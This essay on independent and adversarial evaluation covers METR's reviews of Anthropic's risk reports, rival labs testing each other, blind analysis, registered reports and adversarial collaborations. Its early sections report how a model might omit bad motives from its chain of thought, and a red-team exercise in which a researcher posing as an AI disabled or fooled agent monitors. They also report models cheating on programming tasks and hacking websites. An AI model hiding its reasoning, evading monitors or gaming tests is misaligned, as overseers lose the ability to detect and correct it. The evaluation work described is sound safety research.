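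METR agreed that the risk was low but was less convinced that Anthropic could tell whether a model was hiding something. Anthropic relied partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR argued that a model could learn to leave bad motives out of this text, especially if training had penalized it for writing them down.

Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR needed the right to ask a follow-up question and enough knowledge to see why the answer mattered, but it didn't need to be an opponent to find this mistake.

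An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published one listed 3 and 9. The drop shows that Anthropic responded, but not that its models became safer, because the company could resolve an issue by explaining or rewording a claim.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the five passages Anthropic removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

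METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could hardly have hidden bad goals from the company's tests. It expected models could recognize many of the test scenarios as artificial. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and found that the model cheated in more than 10% of runs on one of METR's own sets of programming tasks. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

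METR's third review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), was the most critical. METR considered whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. It agreed that this was very unlikely but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR instead based its conclusion on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field.

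Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

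Following up on only the worrying answers can turn noise into bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of the five high answers and three of the eleven low ones came from misreading the question. The true number of high answers would still be five, because the mistakes cancel out. But if Anthropic corrected only the mistakes among the high answers, the count would fall to two. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents who gave high answers, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

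METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. It asked for a more accurate description of the result and updated its review on the assumption that Anthropic would make the correction. It also published the original review, so readers can see what METR objected to before Anthropic responded.

METR also took the adversary's role in its Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026, which includes a test of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, playing the part of an AI model trying to evade this software. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.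 METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard.

An evaluator can therefore be independent and still use adversarial methods. The researcher's task was to defeat the monitors, but METR as a whole gained nothing from a bad verdict and reported a partly reassuring result.

### Rivals testing each other

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards to allow the tests.

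As competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI each stood to gain if the other looked bad, so each had the stake that defines an opposed party. But neither had a duty to find fault, and both reported results that favoured the other. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better overall. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more answers.

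Each company knew that the other was about to publish findings on its models. This gave both companies a reason not to exaggerate and a reason to hold back deserved criticism. Either motive would produce a mild report, so readers can't tell which one shaped it unless a third party also tests the models. The tests may also have favoured the company that designed them, since it could already have used them to improve its own models.

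### Reviewers who need to be invited back

An outside reviewer that criticizes a company too harshly may not get access again. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that METR would probably have to recuse itself if the rules for accountants applied to it.

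Anthropic could also veto publication of the early reviews, in March and May 2026. It didn't use the veto, and it let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared. But they wouldn't have learned what a blocked review had found, and a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a finding in advance.

The best reply to this objection is that METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate while Anthropic could still have stopped it from doing so. METR also depends less on AI companies for money than the Gujarat auditors did on the plants they audited. It said in 2025 that it took no payment from the companies for its evaluations, though they gave it free access to models and computing credits. A reviewer known to be lenient would be much less useful, even to a company that wants the public to believe its safety claims.

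However, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. An honest reviewer would do this if the risk was low, but a timid one might also criticize the reasoning and leave the conclusion alone. The Gujarat auditors rarely described a plant as spotless, and many of their false readings were just below the limit. There is no evidence that METR did something similar, but its criticisms can't rule this out because the right answer isn't known. Researchers could use auditing games to test whether auditors who depend on the developer for future access find fewer faults.

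An opponent would face the same problem, because it would need access too. The Gujarat experiment suggests removing the developer's choice of reviewer instead. A regulator could assign reviewers at random from an approved list, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat part of each review.

### Reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic still chooses its reviewers, with some limits. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and says they shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors, must also approve the choice.

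The policy requires an outside review only if the Trust requests one, or if Anthropic concludes that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic's own conclusion therefore partly determines whether anyone outside the company has to check that conclusion.

When Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August 2026, the Trust hadn't asked for a review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report did contain a review by one of Anthropic's own models, Mythos 5, which was neither independent nor an opponent but had access to internal messages, documents and code. The model first disclosed its conflict of interest. It called the section on misalignment largely faithful, but said that part of it was "more reassuring than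 the full record supports" and that Anthropic had removed an important incident from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report after publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight because they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive internal data. In that review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

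| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one employee interview | Could check for confidential information |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto |
| May 2026 | Supplementary document, material from the previous review | Could redact or veto |
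| October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report, extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

The November terms were part of a wider change. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. It also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. METR's access goes well beyond what outside auditors usually get, but the arrangement is still voluntary.

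Even a well-informed reviewer can miss a danger outside the part it reviews. The August report disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons hadn't worked on the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access, though Anthropic's later search found no clearly concerning misuse. The February report had overlooked these platforms as a source of risk. METR hadn't reviewed that report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and neither of its reviews of the August report covered the subject.

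Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps, which is also a purpose of aviation accident reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives an example of how this can help. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when similar events at OpenAI led it to search its own records.

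## Blinding, advance commitment and joint studies

Changing who pays a reviewer can remove reasons to be lenient, but it doesn't stop an honest judge from settling on a view too early, which was Fuller's worry. The argument for opposed parties holds only if neither effort nor procedure can correct this. Spamann's study offers evidence about effort, since reminding law students to be neutral had no detectable effect on them. A procedure gives people something more specific to do than a reminder does, or withholds the information that would sway them.

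### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) thought that many biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with a person's current beliefs. In *Considering the opposite*, they tested this in two experiments with 150 participants, comparing a general appeal for fairness with a specific instruction.

In one experiment, people with firm views on the death penalty read about research for and against its value as a deterrent. People with firm views usually find more fault with the study that contradicts them. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its result had been the opposite. The other experiment was about first impressions. People who want to find out whether a stranger is outgoing tend to ask questions that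 leave room only for an outgoing answer, such as how the stranger would liven up a party.

In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair did. This is probably because biased readers already think they are being fair, so the instruction gives them nothing to change.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the method also works on experts. They studied anchoring, the tendency of a suggested number to pull people's estimates towards it, as when a high asking price makes a used car seem more valuable. Experts who listed arguments against the suggested number were less affected by it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and the arguments simply added together. This suggests that the arguments offset the anchor's effect rather than prevent it, so they could correct too little or too much.

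The technique takes a few minutes and needs no opponent, but people can list only the objections they can think of. More elaborate versions, such as the grid that Otzipka and Volbert tested, don't necessarily work better.

### Hiding the answer from physicists

Blind analysis addresses a bias in when people stop checking their work. A physicist looks for a mistake after getting a surprising number but is more likely to publish an expected one.

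Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10.4, but the published value is 10.0. A new team's software contains an error that is equally likely to push the result down to 10.1 or up to 10.7. If the team gets 10.1, it sees nothing odd and publishes. If it gets 10.7, it searches for the error, fixes it and publishes 10.4. The average published result is 10.25, which is biased towards the old value even though nobody was dishonest. Anthropic's survey had the same problem when the company followed up only the worrying answers.

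In a blind analysis, software adds a secret number to the result, or hides the part of the data where a discovery would appear. The team then tests its methods, corrects mistakes and decides which measurements to discard. Once everyone agrees the analysis is finished, the team reveals the result and publishes it, whatever it is. In the example, the team couldn't tell 10.1 from 10.7, so it would check for errors in both cases or in neither. The average would be 10.4 either way, so blinding would remove the bias even if the team never found the error, although single results would still be wrong by 0.3.

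The physicist Frank Dunnington used blinding in the early 1930s when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His calculation depended on an angle in his apparatus, so he had a machinist set the angle at roughly 340 degrees and didn't measure it exactly until he had finished the rest of the analysis.

In September 2010, a small group of physicists secretly added a fake signal to the data from the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors. Their colleagues found it, spent months checking it and drafted a paper, then learned in March 2011 that it was fake. Like a planted error in a manuscript, the fake signal tested whether the analysts could find something that was there, without anyone having to argue against them. However, a single success can't establish how often they would find such signals.

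The case for blind analysis is based mostly on reasoning like the example above and past measurements that agree with earlier ones more closely than they should. A direct test would be to give the same data to blinded and unblinded teams and compare how far their results leaned towards an expected value.

### The trace before the suspect

A fingerprint examiner compares an often smudged mark from a crime scene with a clear print from a suspect. An examiner who studies the clear print first may start to see its features in the mark. In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the Madrid train bombings. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's prints to features in the mark.

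In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had matched years earlier. The researchers told the examiners it was the pair from the Mayfield case. Three examiners decided that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and only one repeated the original verdict.

Dror and Greg Hampikian reported a similar result for DNA evidence in 2011. In a real rape case, analysts who knew the background had concluded that a suspect could have contributed to a mixed sample. The researchers gave the same evidence to 17 other analysts who did not know the background. One agreed, 12 excluded the suspect, and four found the evidence inconclusive.

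Laboratories can prevent some of this by controlling the order in which examiners see evidence. The examiner studies the trace and records its features and quality before a colleague hands over the suspect's sample for comparison. If the examiner changes the original notes after seeing the sample, the file shows what changed and why. The colleague withholds information that doesn't help to interpret the trace, such as a confession.

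These experiments were small, and they showed how background information sways examiners, not how much the ordering helps. The ordering prevents the suspect's sample from influencing the first reading, but an examiner may still expect a match because police usually send samples from people they already suspect. A laboratory could reduce that expectation by including samples from people with no connection to the case, as in an identity parade.

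### Accepting a study before its results exist

Knowing a study's result can also bias referees. Referees in Emerson's experiment found half as many planted errors in a paper with a positive result as in the same paper with a null result. A registered report prevents this because the main review takes place before anyone knows the result.

The authors submit their question, hypothesis, methods and analysis plan. Referees criticize the plan while the authors can still change it, and the journal then commits to publishing the study whatever the results. After data collection, the referees check that the authors followed the plan. This process removes the journal's reason to prefer positive results, and most of the authors' reason to keep trying different analyses until one gives a positive result.

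Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% figure is too high to be believable. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that it conflicts with the low statistical power of psychology studies (their chance of detecting a real effect). Suppose that half of all hypotheses are true, that studies detect 80% of real effects, and that 5% of studies of false hypotheses are positive by chance. Out of 100 studies, 40 + 2.5 = 42.5 would be positive. To reach 96%, journals would have to publish all of these and fewer than two of the other 57.5, or researchers would have to turn many negative results into positive ones. Even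 if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of studies would be positive.

Researchers chose whether to use registered reports, and they may use them for riskier hypotheses or for repeating findings they doubt, so the gap of 52 percentage points doesn't measure exactly how much bias the format removes. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible part of the explanation. Still, only a very large difference in hypotheses would explain the whole gap.

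### Opponents who design one study

In an adversarial collaboration, two sides that disagree design a test together and state in advance what each result would mean. In a trial, each side instead gathers its own evidence and tries to win. Because the collaborators really disagree and have reputations at stake, the method can't show that evaluation works without opposed parties, only whether those parties need to compete for a judge's verdict.

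Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out a protocol with eight steps:

1. A researcher who wants to publish a rebuttal considers proposing a joint study. If the disagreement is deep, a trusted colleague acts as arbiter.
2. The two sides design a first test. They identify results that would at least partly change their minds, and the arbiter records how they would interpret unwelcome ones.
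3. If they disagree about unpublished data, they repeat that study as part of the test.
4. They accept that the first test will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment.
5. They agree to publish a joint article, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree.
6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. They work to deadlines agreed in advance, because delay breeds discord.
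8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish and warns editors that major revisions may be impossible.

The dispute concerned a famous puzzle in which participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman thought people judge by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group. Ralph Hertwig thought some people misread "and", which can combine two groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues".

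Hertwig proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted the error would disappear. Kahneman predicted it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each group of participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a different description. In the first experiment, they also judged one unrelated category, such as high school teachers. Hertwig asked for a second experiment with no unrelated category, and Kahneman asked for a third with five.

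| Average estimate, out of 100 | One unrelated category | None | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

With the clearer phrase, the error disappeared when people judged the description alone but persisted when they also judged something else. Nobody had predicted this. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error. Kahneman admitted that the second experiment surprised him completely and that people sometimes overcome the tendency to judge by resemblance. They still disagreed about why, but both now thought that comparing categories mattered and suggested further tests.

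Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study with 1,032 people. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* records the outcome as mixed. The error appeared again for Linda but not for a second character, James, and the Linda result did not support Hertwig's explanation. So an ordinary replication by outsiders helped with a question the opponents had left open.

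Mellers and colleagues presented the method as new. In an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later, they acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious adversarial collaboration so far tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and gives a large role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly in the back of the cortex.

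Planning began in 2018. Leading supporters of each theory, including Stanislas Dehaene for the first and Giulio Tononi for the second, worked with neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium. They agreed on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan and lists supporters of both theories as authors.

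The results are in Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and invented symbols for between half a second and 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with magnetic sensors outside the head, or with electrodes already implanted in epilepsy patients' brains. The theories' supporters took no part in collecting or analysing the data. For the imaging and magnetic sensor data, the team refined its analysis on a third of the participants and ran the final tests on the rest.

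| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the image? | In the prefrontal cortex too | Mainly at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | Category in both places; orientation clearly only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when it appears and another when it disappears | Steady activity at the back | A burst only when it appeared; some steady activity at the back, but not for orientation |
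| Which areas synchronize? | Visual areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Visual areas with each other, throughout | Neither pattern on the agreed measure |

Workspace theory's worst result was the missing second burst. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern, although the same analysis detected it elsewhere in the brain. Integrated information theory did worst on the third prediction, because the visual areas didn't stay synchronized. A different measure of synchronization fitted workspace theory better, but Ferrante and colleagues treated that result as exploratory. Without a prior agreement on the main measure, workspace theory's supporters could have presented the exploratory result as the real test.

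Neither side gave up its theory. *GNW theoretical framework*, a reply in defence of workspace theory, says that the experiment confirmed several key predictions. It adds that the experiment couldn't test the most central ones, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because people could see every image clearly. This may be true, but the theory's supporters knew about this limitation when they endorsed the design.

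Supporters of integrated information theory said their first two predictions had succeeded. They suggested the third had failed because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, or because the predicted signal has a different frequency. They also objected that the team had selected electrodes less strictly than planned. Readers can check that complaint because the team had written down its plan.

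Some outsiders were harsher. Zimmer (2025) reports in The New York Times that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper, thought the team hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau then helped write an open letter with 124 signatories that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. The psychologist Joel Snyder argued that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

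Joint design may make this problem worse. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* describes all three predictions as quite peripheral, so a theory could survive even if they failed. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration, suggests a reason. Every theory must make a prediction about the same experiment, and an experiment that all sides can agree on may not test any theory's main claims.

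Gibbons, McBride and colleagues have since planned a test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026). Animal studies allow researchers to record single brain cells, which Ferrante and colleagues couldn't do.

### Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk

Opponents can also look for a shared test when no experiment is possible. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, and the 11 concerned participants were experts in the field. The institute published the study in 2024.

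Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read, debated and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most of the answers were due by 2030.

| Median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecasts. Even this change may not have been caused by debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

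The best crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find certain autonomous abilities in AI systems before 2030. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5. The groups understood each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. They differed more in basic outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group thought that a more intelligent species usually displaces a less intelligent one.

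The two groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Part of the original dispute was therefore about timing and which outcomes to count. The forecasts are from early 2023, so they are a poor guide to what either group thinks now.

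Money doesn't seem to help much either. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament paid people for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The short-term questions will be a better test of who was right once they are settled. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* says that questions due by 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over several years also hold different views on long-term risk.

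### Whether opponents change their minds

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of participants in earlier projects about their experience. Of the 87 people contacted, 29 replied, and they had worked on 13 projects. About 34% of respondents said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

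None of the 29 respondents, 26 adversaries and three arbiters, said that the results favoured their opponent. If every project had produced a clear winner, and winners and losers had been equally willing to reply and to admit the outcome, about 13 of the adversaries would have said so. The results may have been mixed, the losers may not have replied, or people may have read the results in their own favour. Five respondents complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough.

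Another large gap in the survey is that everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. People whose collaborations collapsed might have described the method very differently.

Defenders of adversarial collaboration reply that its success shouldn't be measured by whether participants change their minds. Mellers and colleagues said they still disagreed at the end, and judged their work by whether it produced surprising results and new hypotheses to test. Isch and colleagues argue that many theories in social science hold only in some circumstances, so a good test will often show each side where it is right. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025), subtitled "The Answer Depends on the Question", tested three rival views of how political ideology relates to rigid beliefs in two studies with 6,181 people.

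Another reply is that the audience matters more than the opponents. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Zimmer that the best one can hope for is "that other people may change their minds". Mill similarly thought that free discussion benefited the calmer bystander. This is plausible, but none of these projects measured bystanders' beliefs before and after.

Most survey participants thought the research was better than their other work, and none thought it was worse. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, though nine of them only in particular circumstances. The participants were judging their own papers, so this is weak evidence of quality. The arbiters gave a more specific reason to think the method helps. They could see which choices each team would have made alone, and how those choices could have led to confident, contradictory results.

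*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a better outcome from a joint study of whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. AI models listed the two camps' conflicting claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined and registered in advance. People overestimated the share, and did so more when the faces belonged to a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps were closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses. The project had no comparison group without AI, so the convergence may owe more to the narrow question and clear data than to the AI.

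### Faults nobody thought to look for

All these procedures require someone to choose the question first. Suppose a registered report tests whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the drug also damages the liver. Careful planning and blinding can make the blood pressure result trustworthy, but they won't reveal the damage if nobody tests the patients' livers. Similarly, an examiner who studies every trace in the right order won't notice that someone swapped two samples before they reached the laboratory.

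Blinding also doesn't help with an assumption that everyone shares, which was Longino's concern. An adversarial collaboration is better at exposing such assumptions because its participants start from different ones. One respondent to the survey by Isch and colleagues said that having to justify choices to another team revealed that some of them looked arbitrary. But opponents can also share a mistake. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the main lesson of the Cogitate test is about the measurements rather than the theories. Both camps had accepted those measurements, so neither had much reason to question them beforehand.

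Defenders answer that committing to one question doesn't stop anyone from asking others. A registered report can include unplanned analyses if it labels them. The protocol by Mellers and colleagues gives each side an extra experiment for the same reason, and their most interesting result came from the one Hertwig requested after seeing the first set of data. But Hertwig was following up a result he disliked. A team that is content with its first answer may never ask further questions unless looking for more problems is part of somebody's job.
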